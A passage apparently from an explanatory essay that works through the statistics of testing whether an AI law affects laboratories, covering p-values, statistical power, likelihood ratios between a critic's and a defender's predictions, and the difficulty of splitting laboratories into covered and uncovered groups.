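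Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six, so the result falls well short of the usual 5% standard for significance. With two successes in the covered group, the uncovered group would need eight out of ten to reach that standard. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, a study of this size would produce a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

A result of two against six would still be some evidence. If a critic had predicted success rates of 20% and 60% beforehand, and a defender had predicted 40% for both groups, the result would be about 5.6 times as likely under the critic's prediction as under the defender's. That is a reason to write predictions down early, since anyone can choose rates that fit the data afterwards.

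The researchers would also need a sound way to divide laboratories into covered and uncovered groups. They could not use the American compute threshold, because a laboratory that stayed below 10^26 FLOP would have little chance of matching leaders at 10^27. The uncovered group would do worse whatever effect the law had. They would have to divide laboratories by revenue or customer location, and both affect a laboratory's chances in other ways.

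Doubling the sample to 40 laboratories would help a great deal, because 4 successes out of 20 against 12 out of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.02. But that sample would need to include nearly every new research-led laboratory that Radical Ventures counts.
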